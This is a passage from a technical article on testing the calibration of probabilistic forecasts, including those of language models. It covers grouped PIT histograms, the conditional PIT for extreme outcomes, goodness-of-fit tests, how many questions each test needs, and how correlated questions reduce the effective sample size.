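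### Separate histograms for groups of questions

A poor score doesn't show which questions cause the problem. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, recommends dividing the forecasts into groups and plotting a histogram for each. If the forecasts are reliable, each histogram should be flat. The auditor can group questions by anything known before the outcome, including the system's stated median or width. The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the PIT values, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find a group that looks bad by chance.

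The table shows how this works for the three forecasters above. A calibrated forecaster would have 10% in every cell.

| Forecaster | Group | Lowest of ten bins | Highest of ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamill's | Stated SD of 1.3 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Hamill's | Stated SD of 1 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Unfocused | Stated median above 0 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Unfocused | Stated median below 0 | 7.2% | 12.8% |
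| Long-run | μ above 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| Long-run | μ below 0 | 19.0% | 1.0% |

Grouping by stated width separates the hump-shaped histogram from the U-shaped one in Hamill's forecaster. Grouping by stated median reveals the unfocused forecaster's errors because its high forecasts are more often too high. This kind of error also matters when someone keeps only the answers that a reward model (a model that predicts how good answers are) scores highest.

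The long-run forecaster always states the same distribution, so the auditor needs outside information, such as another forecaster's predictions, to find its fault. Strähl and Ziegel call a forecaster cross-calibrated if its PIT values are uniform whatever its competitors predicted. Here the ideal forecaster's median is μ, so grouping by that median would produce the last two rows of the table.

When each forecast is a set of samples, grouping questions by forecast can make a consistent system look inconsistent, as Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012) show in *Rank Histograms of Stratified Monte Carlo Ensembles*. Suppose that on every question the outcome and a single sample are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Over all the questions, the outcome falls below the sample half the time, as it should. But among the questions with a positive sample, it falls below the sample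 75% of the time, because many of those samples are high by luck.

In *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020) avoid this by computing the grouping value from the samples and the outcome together, treating them all alike. In the example, one could group by the average of the sample and the outcome. Whatever that average is, each is equally likely to be the larger, so the histogram stays flat. The problem does not arise when grouping by outside information, such as an earlier observation or a separate model's forecast.

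The main drawback of grouping is that each group has fewer questions. With 200 questions and a calibrated system, the share in each of ten bins has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Dividing the questions into five equal groups raises this to 4.7 points within each group, almost half the expected share of 10%. A few wide bins are then more useful than ten narrow ones, and a test within each group has less power than one on the whole set.

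Strähl and Ziegel show how severe this problem can be with a test for yes/no forecasts. Two forecasters each choose one of five probability ranges for each question, giving 25 possible combinations. A forecaster passes if, for every combination that occurs, the observed frequency falls within the range they chose. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 questions and 85% of the time with a million, because some combinations were very rare. The test makes no allowance for chance. One that did would need fewer questions, but rare groups would still provide little information.

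### Regressing PIT values on features of the question

Instead of dividing questions into groups, an auditor can estimate how the distribution of PIT values varies with the questions' features. Dey and colleagues developed a method for this called **Cal-PIT**. It estimates

r(γ; x) = P(u ≤ γ | x),

the probability that the PIT value is at most γ on questions with features x. If the system is conditionally calibrated with respect to those features, r(γ; x) = γ for every γ and x.

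For each question in a calibration set, separate from the data used to train the system, the auditor draws several random levels γ between 0 and 1. For each level, the auditor records a 1 if the question's PIT value is at or below it and a 0 otherwise. The auditor then fits a regression to predict these ones and zeros from γ and the question's features, x. Dey and colleagues mostly use a neural network whose output, like a CDF, never falls as γ rises. Plotting the prediction r against γ for a chosen x gives a calibration curve for questions of that kind, even if no question in the set has exactly those features.

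The estimated curve also provides a correction. If F̂(y | x) is the CDF that the system stated, the corrected CDF is

F̃(y | x) = r(F̂(y | x); x).

For example, if 12% of outcomes on similar questions fall below the stated 5% quantile, the correction relabels that value as the 12% quantile.

Drawing more levels for each question doesn't create more outcomes, so Cal-PIT still needs a lot of data. Dey and colleagues tested it on simulated data with two features, using half of each sample to train a model and half to correct it. Of the methods they compared, which included several conformal ones, only Cal-PIT consistently reached the nominal 90% coverage across the range of features, and it needed samples of at least 2,000. In another example with one feature, they used 10,000 calibration cases to learn how the outcomes' skewness and tails varied. Few sets of forecasting questions for language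 models are this large. Cal-PIT also can't find errors that depend on features the auditor left out.

Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, adapt the method to smaller samples. They assume that the PIT values on each kind of question follow a distribution from a simple family, such as the Kumaraswamy family, whose CDF is

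G(u) = 1 − (1 − uᵃ)ᵇ.

With a = b = 1, this is the uniform distribution. Other values give a slope, a U or a hump. The regression then only has to estimate how a and b vary with the features, instead of a whole curve for each x. But this family can't represent a wave or a spike, so the method would misdescribe those faults. Cucuzzella and colleagues used such maps to study the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of storm intensity, where rapid changes are dangerous but too rare for a fully flexible estimate.

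### The trap of grouping by outcome

A histogram of only the questions that turned out to have extreme answers will not be flat, even for an ideal forecaster, so an uneven histogram of those questions does not by itself show that a system was miscalibrated.

Suppose that x and e are independent and both standard normal, and that the outcome is y = x + e. The forecaster sees x but not e, and states N(x, 1). This is the best possible forecast, and its 90% interval, x ± 1.645, contains the outcome 90% of the time for every value of x. Now consider only the cases with y = 3. Such a high outcome usually means that both x and e were high. Given y = 3, the error e follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, so the interval contains the outcome with probability

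Φ((1.645 − 1.5)/√0.5) − Φ((−1.645 − 1.5)/√0.5) = 0.58.

In nearly all the misses, the outcome is above the interval, which makes the forecaster look both biased and overconfident. Coverage is 98% at y = 0 and 31% at y = 4. A forecaster without access to e could avoid this pattern only by making its forecasts worse elsewhere.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that evaluating forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. In a simulation scaled so that the outcomes had a variance of 1, the paper compared the ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. But among outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the error was 1.35 for the ideal forecaster and only 1.16 for the extremist.

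People often evaluate forecasts this way without noticing. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* gives the example of a shop that checks how well it predicted demand only after it runs out of strawberries by midday. A benchmark that breaks down coverage by the size of the true answer has the same problem.

*Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables* (Bellier, Zin and Bontron, 2017) recommends grouping cases by forecast when using rank histograms. To study extremes, an auditor can select the questions for which the system gave an extreme outcome a high probability. This is a fair test, but it leaves out the extreme outcomes to which the system gave a low probability, and those may be the ones of most interest.

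### The conditional PIT

There is a valid way to examine only the extreme outcomes. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, use the **conditional PIT**, which compares each selected outcome with the part of the stated distribution that lies in the selected range. For a range from a to b, the value is

u = (F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)),

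computed only for outcomes in that range. For outcomes above a threshold a, F(b) is 1.

In the example above, suppose the auditor selects all outcomes above 3. If x = 1 and y = 3.4, the ordinary PIT value is Φ(2.4) = 0.992, which looks like a large miss. The forecast gave a probability of 0.023 to outcomes above 3 and 0.008 to outcomes above 3.4, so the conditional PIT value is 1 − 0.008/0.023, or about 0.64, which is unremarkable for an outcome above 3. This works because, given x and y > 3, the outcome follows the ideal forecaster's distribution cut off below 3. The conditional PIT values are uniform for every x, so they remain uniform when the auditor pools them.

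The conditional PIT tests the stated severity of extreme outcomes but not how often the system expects them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models (2025)* points out that this frequency needs a separate check. Wessel and Allen require the average probability assigned to the range to equal the share of all outcomes that fall in it. In the example, 1.7% of outcomes exceed 3, and the ideal forecaster's stated probabilities also average 1.7%. An auditor needs all the questions for this check, including those whose outcomes were not extreme. The distinction between occurrence and severity comes from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts (2024)*, which applied it to outcomes above increasingly high thresholds.

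Passing both checks doesn't establish conditional calibration. The long-run forecaster passes them for any range, because the outcomes as a whole follow its distribution. The checks also need enough outcomes in the range, and checks on a narrow range show little about the rest of the distribution.

Wessel and Allen studied a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices a day ahead, and the conditional PIT showed a fault that the ordinary histogram did not. Prices can fall below zero when supply exceeds demand, and they did so in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. Over all hours in 2019 and 2020, the network's PIT values were nearly uniform. The network predicted about the right frequency of negative prices but overpredicted how far below zero they would fall.

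They also tried several corrections. The calibration errors below are based on squared gaps between the observed and expected shares of PIT values at ten levels.

| Correction | Error, all prices | Error, negative prices | Mean CRPS (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| Adjust quantiles using all PIT values | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| Adjust according to the stated distribution | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 2.78 |
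| Adjust separately within price ranges | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

Negative prices are rare, which explains part of the difference between the two error columns, since chance makes a smaller set of PIT values less even. But with several hundred independent hours, chance would produce an error of at most a few thousandths, far less than 0.06. The most common correction, which uses all the PIT values together, had almost nothing to correct and left the fault in place. The correction aimed at auto-calibration made the fault worse, although in theory an auto-calibrated forecast would also be calibrated for negative prices.

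Wessel and Allen's method, in the last row, adjusts the conditional distribution within each of five price ranges, then rescales each range's probability to match how often prices fell in it. It removed most of the error for negative prices but raised the mean CRPS by about 2%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much negative prices matter to the user.

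## Statistical tests and how many questions they need

Even a calibrated system's PIT histogram is uneven, because chance affects how many outcomes fall in each bin. With 100 questions and ten bins, each bin holds 10 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Because any of the ten bins could have an unusual count, about a third of calibrated systems would have at least one bin with 16 or more outcomes, and about a fifth would have at least one with four or fewer.

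A statistical test reduces the PIT values to one number and compares it with the numbers that calibrated systems produce by chance. The **p-value** is the probability that a calibrated system would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. An auditor who rejects every system with a p-value below 5% will wrongly reject 5% of calibrated systems. The test's **power** is the probability that it detects a given miscalibration. The tests below assume that the questions are independent, but Bröcker (2018) notes in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* that this is not true in general.

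### Judging flatness by eye

In *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, more than 15 statisticians labelled 432 histograms as uniform or not. Let h be a bar's height divided by the height it would have in a flat histogram, so that h = 1.2 means 20% too many outcomes in that bin. The rule that best matched their labels rejected a histogram if the average of (h − 1)² over its bins exceeded 0.1, and it agreed with four labels out of five.

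Multiplying that average by the number of questions gives the chi-square statistic described below, so judging the histogram by eye can be compared with a formal test. With 100 questions and ten bins, about 35% of calibrated systems exceed the threshold. With 1,000 questions almost none do, but some systems with real faults also stay below it. For example, if the stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.2, the average is only about 0.06. Most viewers would accept that histogram, but a chi-square test on 1,000 questions would almost always reject it.

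Using fewer bins reduces false alarms. For 100 questions, the paper suggests five bins if viewers should wrongly reject only 5% of calibrated systems, and six if 10% is acceptable. With nine bins, they would wrongly reject about a third. For 50 questions, the corresponding numbers are two, three and five bins. The paper advises against ever using two bins, because the histogram then can't show whether the distributions are too wide or too narrow. For sets this small, it recommends relying on a test instead of the histogram.

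### Tests on bin counts

The traditional test is Pearson's **chi-square test**. If bin j should hold e_j outcomes and actually holds b_j, the statistic is

X² = Σ (b_j − e_j)² / e_j.

With ten bins, 5% of calibrated systems have an X² above 16.9. Stan's *testing uniformity*, a page from the manual of a statistical programming language, notes that the bins need not be equally wide, so the test also works for systems that state only a few quantiles. In the earlier example with 200 questions and five quantiles, which make six bins, the system that halved its standard deviations has an X² of about 218, well above the 5% threshold of 11.1. These thresholds are approximate, and a common rule of thumb is to trust them only if the expected count in every bin is at least five.

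The chi-square test ignores the order of the bins. The tutorial *flatness package, illustrated with weather ensemble forecasts* shows this with an example based on Elmore's *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005). It draws 420 random ranks, sorts them into 21 bins and gets an X² of 26.7, which is not unusually high. Rearranging the bars from shortest to tallest makes the histogram slope steeply but doesn't change X².

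As a remedy, Jolliffe and Primo proposed in 2008 to split X² into parts that correspond to particular shapes. The auditor first computes the scaled deviation (b_j − e)/√e for each of the equal bins. The squares of these deviations add up to X². The auditor then chooses a set of weights that describes a shape, such as a straight line. The weights must sum to zero and their squares must sum to one. The auditor multiplies each deviation by its weight, adds up the products, and squares the total. For a calibrated system, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If the weights for different shapes are uncorrelated, their parts of X² are independent.

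Suppose that 100 PIT values fall into ten bins as 6, 8, 7, 10, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Then X² is 6.0, with a p-value of 0.74, so the chi-square test finds no significant unevenness. But a straight-line trend across the bins accounts for 5.6 of that 6.0, and testing the trend alone gives a p-value of 0.018. The chi-square test misses the trend because it compares the total with what nine independent kinds of unevenness would produce by chance.

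The flatness tutorial includes two years of temperature forecasts for Blagnac in France, from five weather centres. The Canadian centre's original forecasts had 20 samples each, and 78% of the observations were above all 20, when about 5% should have been, so the miscalibration is clear without a test. After a statistical correction, the five centres had X² values between 35 and 104. Two were below the 5% threshold of 43.8 and passed, including the UK Met Office at 35.4. But the U-shaped part of the Met Office's X², calculated from the published counts, is 6.1, with a p-value of 0.013. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because an auditor who tests three shapes for each of five centres would find at least one p-value that low about 18% of the time even if every centre were calibrated.

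The choice of shapes also requires care. The tutorial shows that a U, a V and a pair of raised ends overlap so much that the software has to alter them before it can test them separately, and the altered shapes may no longer look like the originals. *A new set of tools for goodness-of-fit validation* (2022) argues more generally that the components of a chi-square statistic are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the bins.

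For simple histogram shapes, a chi-square test is often more powerful with fewer bins, although *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* argues that reducing the number of bins generally makes tests less powerful because it discards information. One of the paper's own examples is a histogram that rises steadily from two-thirds of the average height to four-thirds. To detect this slope with 80% power at the 5% level, a chi-square test needs about 340 questions with five bins, 430 with ten and 560 with 20, because the extra bins add chance variation but show almost nothing new about the slope. The test for a slope needs only about 210 questions with ten bins. More bins do help a chi-square test detect a narrow spike.

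The same paper cites a 2019 comparison by Wilks, who recommended the chi-square test over the reliability index and an entropy statistic because it was generally more powerful. All three ignore the order of the bins, so the recommendation doesn't cover tests designed to detect a sloped or U-shaped pattern across them.

### Tests without bins

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** uses the largest vertical gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal. If Ĝ(p) is the share of PIT values at or below p, the statistic is

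D = max |Ĝ(p) − p| over all p.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the diagonal and the cumulative curve of the percentiles at which the true answers fall in their forecasts. At the 5% level, the threshold for this gap is about 1.36/√N, or 0.136 for 100 questions. The test is much better at detecting bias than wrong spread. A bias of half a stated standard deviation creates a gap of 0.20 in the middle of the curve. If the stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.5, the largest gap is only 0.10, because the curve crosses the diagonal at the median, with the left half above it and the right half below.

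The simulations in *Strong approximations for the p-fold integrated empirical process* (2016) show how large this difference is. The table gives the share of simulated sets of 100 values in which each test detected the fault at the 5% level. The fourth column gives the best result for each shape from three variants the study also tried, which integrate the gap before taking its maximum. The last column was calculated separately, for a test of the mean PIT value (for the slope) or the PIT variance (for the hump and the U).

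| Shape | Share in the lowest and highest tenth | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Best integrated variant | Mean or variance of PIT values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 14.6% and 3.2% | 70% | 83% | 95% |
| Hump | 4.5% and 4.5% | 7% | 33% | 97% |
| U | 14.2% and 14.2% | 17% | 24% | 89% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the hump barely more often than it would have rejected a calibrated system. A high p-value from this test alone is therefore weak evidence that the spread is right.

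The tests in the last column use the mean and variance of the PIT values, the quick checks described earlier. For a calibrated system, their standard errors are 0.289/√N and 0.075/√N. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) checks both for rain forecasts and adds a Jolliffe-Primo test. Neyman's smooth test, whose formula appears in *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025), combines the two:

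12N (mean of u − ½)² + 5N (mean of 6(u − ½)² − ½)².

With enough questions, this statistic exceeds 5.99 for 5% of calibrated systems. It detects the same kinds of faults in unbinned values that the slope and U-shaped parts of X² detect in bins. It misses faults that leave both averages unchanged.

The **Anderson-Darling test** also measures gaps between the curve and the diagonal, but it averages their squares and gives those near the ends more weight:

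A² = N ∫ (Ĝ(p) − p)² / (p(1 − p)) dp.

Dividing by p(1 − p) matters because the curve has little room to vary near 0 and 1, so a small gap there is stronger evidence than the same gap in the middle. For example, *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) re-examines FRStat, a forensic program that assesses how similar two fingerprints are, and tests the distribution that its developers had fitted to the similarity scores. The Anderson-Darling test showed clearly that the distribution was wrong in the tails, where the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test lacked power.

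A PIT value of exactly 0 or 1 makes A² infinite. This can happen by rounding, since ordinary software stores Φ(8.3) as 1.

*Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests* simulated sets of 100 values and found that no test was best for every fault. The Neyman, Anderson-Darling and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests responded to shifts in the mean, and Anderson-Darling was especially good at detecting deviations at the ends. Kuiper's and Watson's tests were useful for detecting wrong spread. Kuiper's test adds the largest gap above the diagonal to the largest gap below it, so both halves of a U-shaped histogram increase the statistic. For systems that answer with samples, *Cramér-von Mises statistics for discrete distributions* (Choulakian, Lockhart and Stephens) provides versions of the Watson and Anderson-Darling tests that apply directly to ranks.

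### Tests on the normal scale

Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management*, proposed converting PIT values to the normal scale, as described earlier but without the minus sign, and then applying the standard tests for normal data. With m for the mean of the converted values and s² for their variance, the likelihood-ratio statistic for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is

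LR = N (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A calibrated system's likelihood ratio statistic (LR) exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. If 100 converted values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, LR is 16.5, with a p-value of about 0.0003. The expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for such a system is 0.06, less than half that test's threshold. The full version of the likelihood ratio test also checks whether successive values are correlated.

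The statistic uses only the mean and variance of the converted values, so the test isn't designed to detect the heavy-tailed and skewed outcomes described earlier, which leave both unchanged. Ghalanos's *BerkowitzTest* documents an R implementation that therefore also reports the Jarque-Bera test, which checks skewness and the heaviness of the tails. The implementation also has a version of the main test that uses only the detailed values in one tail, for auditors who care mainly about large losses.

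Like the pull width, LR is very sensitive to single large misses. If one of 100 otherwise calibrated answers has a pull of 10, s² is about 2 and LR is about 31. The test correctly rejects calibration, since a calibrated system would almost never miss by that much. But an auditor looking only at LR could conclude that all the distributions are too narrow, so they should repeat the test without the most extreme answers before recommending a correction.

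### How many questions are needed

If the errors are normal, the standard error of the pull width is about 1/√(2N), or 0.07 for 100 questions. To find the number of questions needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor can use

N ≈ 3.92 / (ln k)²,

where k is the true pull width. The constant is half the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which are the normal quantiles for the 5% level and 80% power. For k = 1.1 the formula gives about 430 questions.

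The table compares several tests for detecting two small faults. In the first, the stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.1. In the second, every estimate is off by 0.2 stated standard deviations in the same direction. The calculations assume normal errors and use large-sample approximations.

| Test | Questions needed, pull width of 1.1 | Questions needed, bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
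| Pull width | 430 | Can't detect it |
| Mean pull | Can't detect it | 200 |
| Berkowitz's LR | 500 | 240 |
| Variance or mean of PIT values | 550 | 210 |
| U-shaped or straight-line part of X², ten bins | 670 | 210 |
| Chi-square, ten bins | 1,200 | 400 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 630 | 16,000 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need several thousand questions to detect the first fault, since the expected gap doesn't even reach the threshold until there are about 3,500. For the second fault, the expected gap reaches the threshold at about 290 questions.

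Coverage is a reasonable way to check spread, although it discards some information. It is poor at detecting bias, because a small shift pushes some outcomes out of the interval on one side and brings almost as many in on the other. Detecting a width of 1.1 from coverage would take about 1,240 questions with 50% intervals, twice as many as with 90% intervals.

Larger faults take far fewer questions to detect. Detecting a width of 1.2 takes about 120 questions by pull width and 165 by 90% coverage. For a width of 1.5, pull width needs about 25 and coverage about 30. With 100 questions, the smallest width that an auditor can detect with 80% power is about 1.22. With 1,000 questions, the number in QuantSightBench, it is about 1.06. An auditor should report the smallest detectable width with any passing result, because finding no miscalibration is much weaker evidence after 50 questions than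 after 1,000.

The figures for the pull width are too low if the errors have heavy tails. In general, the standard error of the pull width is about k√((κ − 1)/(4N)), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness that equals 3 for a normal distribution. For double-exponential errors, κ is 6, and the auditor needs about 2.5 times as many questions as for normal errors. For Student t errors with three degrees of freedom, κ is infinite and the formula fails. A coverage count avoids this problem because a calibrated system's misses are binomial whatever the shape of its distributions. A coverage test may therefore be the better choice when errors are heavy-tailed, even for checking spread.

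### One joint test instead of many coverage tests

If an auditor checks coverage at ten levels with independent tests at 5% significance, a calibrated system will fail at least one test 40% of the time. The usual solution is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the 5% among the tests, so that each of the ten uses 0.5%. Valentin objects that this is wasteful because coverage counts at neighbouring levels use almost the same outcomes. For levels s < t, the covariance of the two coverage rates is s(1 − t)/N. The correlation between the coverage of 50% and 55% intervals is therefore 0.90, so the second test adds little information but still uses up part of the 5%.

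Valentin recommends replacing the separate tests with one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the folded PIT values, whose cumulative curve is the coverage curve. The system passes if its coverage at every level is within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2N)) of the nominal level. This tolerance is 13.6 percentage points for 100 questions and 7.1 for 365. Folding also makes the test more sensitive to wrong spread because it adds the gaps on the two sides of the median. A pull width of 1.1, for example, creates a gap of 0.046 instead of 0.023.

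The joint test is more powerful than the Bonferroni-corrected coverage tests only for some faults, although Valentin presents it as strictly more powerful. It allows the same deviation at every level, while chance variation is much smaller near 0% and 100% than in the middle. For one-sided tests with 365 questions and 18 levels, the joint test allows a shortfall of 6.4 points everywhere, while the Bonferroni tests allow 7.3 points at the 50% level but only about 3 at the 95% level. The joint test is stricter between roughly 27% and 74%, and looser outside that range.

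In Valentin's example, a simple statistical model forecast the next day's maximum temperature at one weather station throughout 2016. The Bonferroni tests rejected the model because its coverage was too low at several high levels, but the one-sided joint test passed it. Valentin describes this as an advantage of the joint test, but the test may equally have failed to detect intervals that were too narrow at the levels that matter most for safety. With 100 questions, a system could pass the one-sided joint test even if its 99% intervals missed 12 outcomes instead of the expected one. An auditor who cares about such intervals should test them directly or use the Anderson-Darling test.

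### Rejecting only overconfidence

In safety-critical applications, intervals that are too narrow are usually more dangerous than ones that are too wide. Valentin therefore proposes one-sided tests, which reject a system only if its coverage is too low. For the joint test, the allowed shortfall at the 5% level is √(ln(1/0.05)/(2N)), or 12.2 percentage points for 100 questions. A system that doubles all its standard deviations would pass, so the test makes sense only alongside a measure of sharpness or a proper score.

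Bias can make a system fail the one-sided test, although Valentin claims that the test is "effectively blind to bias" because bias moves the folded PIT values towards 0. If the errors are normal, or have any other symmetric distribution with a single peak, bias moves these values towards 1, because the outcomes are further from the stated medians and every central interval contains fewer of them. Valentin's equations show that the folded curve is the coverage curve, so anything that lowers coverage can make the system fail.

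The size of the effect depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the stated standard deviations are correct.

| Bias, in stated SDs | Largest loss of coverage | Questions at which the one-sided test rejects about half of such systems or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 points | 6,700 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 points | 440 |
| 1 | 20.7 points | 35 |

For small biases, the loss of coverage is proportional to the square of the bias, which is why the test seems to miss them in small question sets. But a system whose estimates are all one standard deviation too high would fail about 95% of the time with 100 questions. Failing such a system is desirable for safety, since its intervals do miss too often. But because bias alone can cause a rejection, a rejection doesn't show that the stated uncertainties are too small. Valentin recommends widening all the distributions until the test passes, but if the cause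 is a bias, shifting the estimates would restore coverage without widening them.

The weather example also only weakly supports the claim that the folded test is blind to bias. The two-sided test on the unfolded PIT values rejected the forecasts with a p-value of 0.001, and Valentin attributes this to a small bias that the folded test did not detect. A constant bias would have to be roughly a quarter of the stated standard deviation, or about 0.8 °C, to produce that p-value, but the average forecast was within 0.1 °C of the average temperature. Skewed errors are a more likely explanation, because they can move the outcomes away from the stated medians while leaving the average error at zero.

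### Allowing for small faults

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so a powerful test will reject any system if given enough questions. If the true pull width is 1 + ε, the width measured on N questions will on average be about ε√(2N) standard errors from 1. A system with a width of 1.01 would therefore fail about half the time with 20,000 questions, although hardly any user would notice the difference.

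Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, describe a way to judge whether a detected fault matters. If π(u) is the true density of the PIT values, then

∫ π(u) ln π(u) du

is the largest average improvement in the log score that anyone could achieve by correcting the distributions on the basis of their PIT values. For normal errors, it is 0.0001 per question for a width of 1.01, 0.01 for 1.1 and 0.22 for 1.5. When Wu and Griffin recalibrated forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation, the PIT values generally became more uniform, but accuracy improved mainly where the original forecasts had been poorly calibrated. Computed from a pooled histogram, the measure covers only faults that a single correction for all questions could fix.

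Valentin solves this by building a tolerance into the test. The engineer chooses an acceptable loss of coverage, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points, and the system fails only if its coverage falls short by more than this tolerance plus the allowance for chance. In the weather example, a tolerance of 2 points was enough for the forecasts to pass the Bonferroni tests. For an unbiased system with normal errors, 2 points corresponds to a pull width of about 1.04, and 5 points to about 1.11. If the stated spread is right, a tolerance of 2 points also permits a bias of 0.29 standard deviations, however many questions there are.

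The same error in percentage points can matter much more at high confidence levels. A tolerance of 5 points allows 50% intervals to cover only 45% of outcomes, which few users would mind. But it also allows 99% intervals to cover only 94%, which means six times as many misses as stated. For high levels, it would be better to limit the miss rate, for example to twice the nominal rate.

Valentin calls the result an equivalence test, but it assumes that the system is acceptable until the data show otherwise, whereas a standard equivalence test assumes that the system is unacceptable. A small question set therefore makes Valentin's test easier to pass. With 20 questions and a tolerance of 2 points, a system could pass even if its 90% intervals contained only 13 of the 20 outcomes.

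Requiring evidence that a system is close to calibrated takes more questions than looking for evidence that it isn't. Suppose a certifier requires evidence, at the 5% level, that a system's 90% intervals cover at least 85% of outcomes. A perfectly calibrated system would need about 280 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. Raising the required coverage to 88% would increase that to about 1,550.

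## Related, leaked and repeatedly checked questions

The question counts in the previous section apply to independent questions, but the outcomes of real-world questions often share causes. Suppose a set of 300 questions asks about ten commodity prices in each of 30 months. A sudden tariff could push several prices outside their stated intervals in the same month, so ten results from that month give less evidence than ten results from unrelated questions.

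Let N be the number of questions, m the number in each group, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same group. The average of the N results then varies by chance as much as the average of

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. This is the **effective sample size**. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 questions are worth 300/3.7, or about 81. The denominator comes from the variance of a group's total. Ten results with a variance of v each contribute 10v, and the 90 ordered pairs among them add 90ρv, which makes 10v(1 + 9ρ).

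An auditor who ignores the groups can mistake chance for miscalibration. A calibrated system's 90% intervals miss 30 of the 300 outcomes on average. If the misses are independent, their number has a standard deviation of 5.2, so 45 misses would be strong evidence of miscalibration (p ≈ 0.004). If misses in the same group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 10 and 45 misses are unremarkable. A coverage test at the 5% level that treated the questions as independent would then reject about 31% of calibrated systems.

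Adding questions to the same groups barely raises the effective sample size. With 100 questions a month, the set would grow to 3,000 questions but would be worth only 98 independent ones, and adding more questions about those 30 months could never raise that above 30/0.3 = 100. Adding months raises the effective sample size in proportion to the number of months.

The value of ρ depends on what the auditor averages. If pulls are normal and have a correlation of 0.3 within a group, their squares have a correlation of 0.3² = 0.09. The 300 questions are then equivalent to 81 independent questions for estimating the mean pull and 166 for estimating the pull width. A shared cause therefore usually weakens a check for bias more than a check for spread. The exception is a cause that makes every outcome in a group more volatile without moving them all in the same direction.

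### Bets on a hidden common event

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a shared cause rewards overconfidence. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. Every later flip in a series has a 2/3 chance of heads if that toss lands heads, and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. Forecasters must state a probability for each later flip before seeing any. The table gives the expected log score per flip (lower is better).

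| Stated probability of heads | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The forecaster who states 1/2 is calibrated and has the best average score. But in a long series, a forecaster who always states 2/3 wins half the time. In a contest among all three, the calibrated forecaster always comes second.

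Calibration checks fail in the same way. When the hidden coin lands heads, the forecaster who bet on heads looks perfectly calibrated, and a standard test on 100 flips rejects the calibrated forecaster about 90% of the time. The correlation between any two flips is only 1/9, but because all the flips belong to one group, 100 of them count as 100/12, or about eight, independent flips. No number of flips counts as more than nine.

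Many answers in a forecasting benchmark can depend on a single event, such as an election. A model that answers questions in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 should average over both possible winners of the presidential election, but a model that treats one winner as certain has a better chance of topping the ranking. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models do anything similar, since their answers are not very consistent with one another. Even without any such strategy, when a benchmark compares many models with different biases, the top model is likely to be one whose bias happened to match events.

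Paleka and colleagues also imagine a set of 100 questions about who will become Pope, one for each of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated on this set. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each. If a front-runner wins, one in five of the 10% forecasts has come true, so this forecaster looks less calibrated. They see this as calibration penalizing useful forecasts, but a better explanation is that a single event decides all 100 questions. The better-informed forecaster gave a 50% chance that one of the five would win, so a win by one of them is no evidence of miscalibration.

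### Resampling by group

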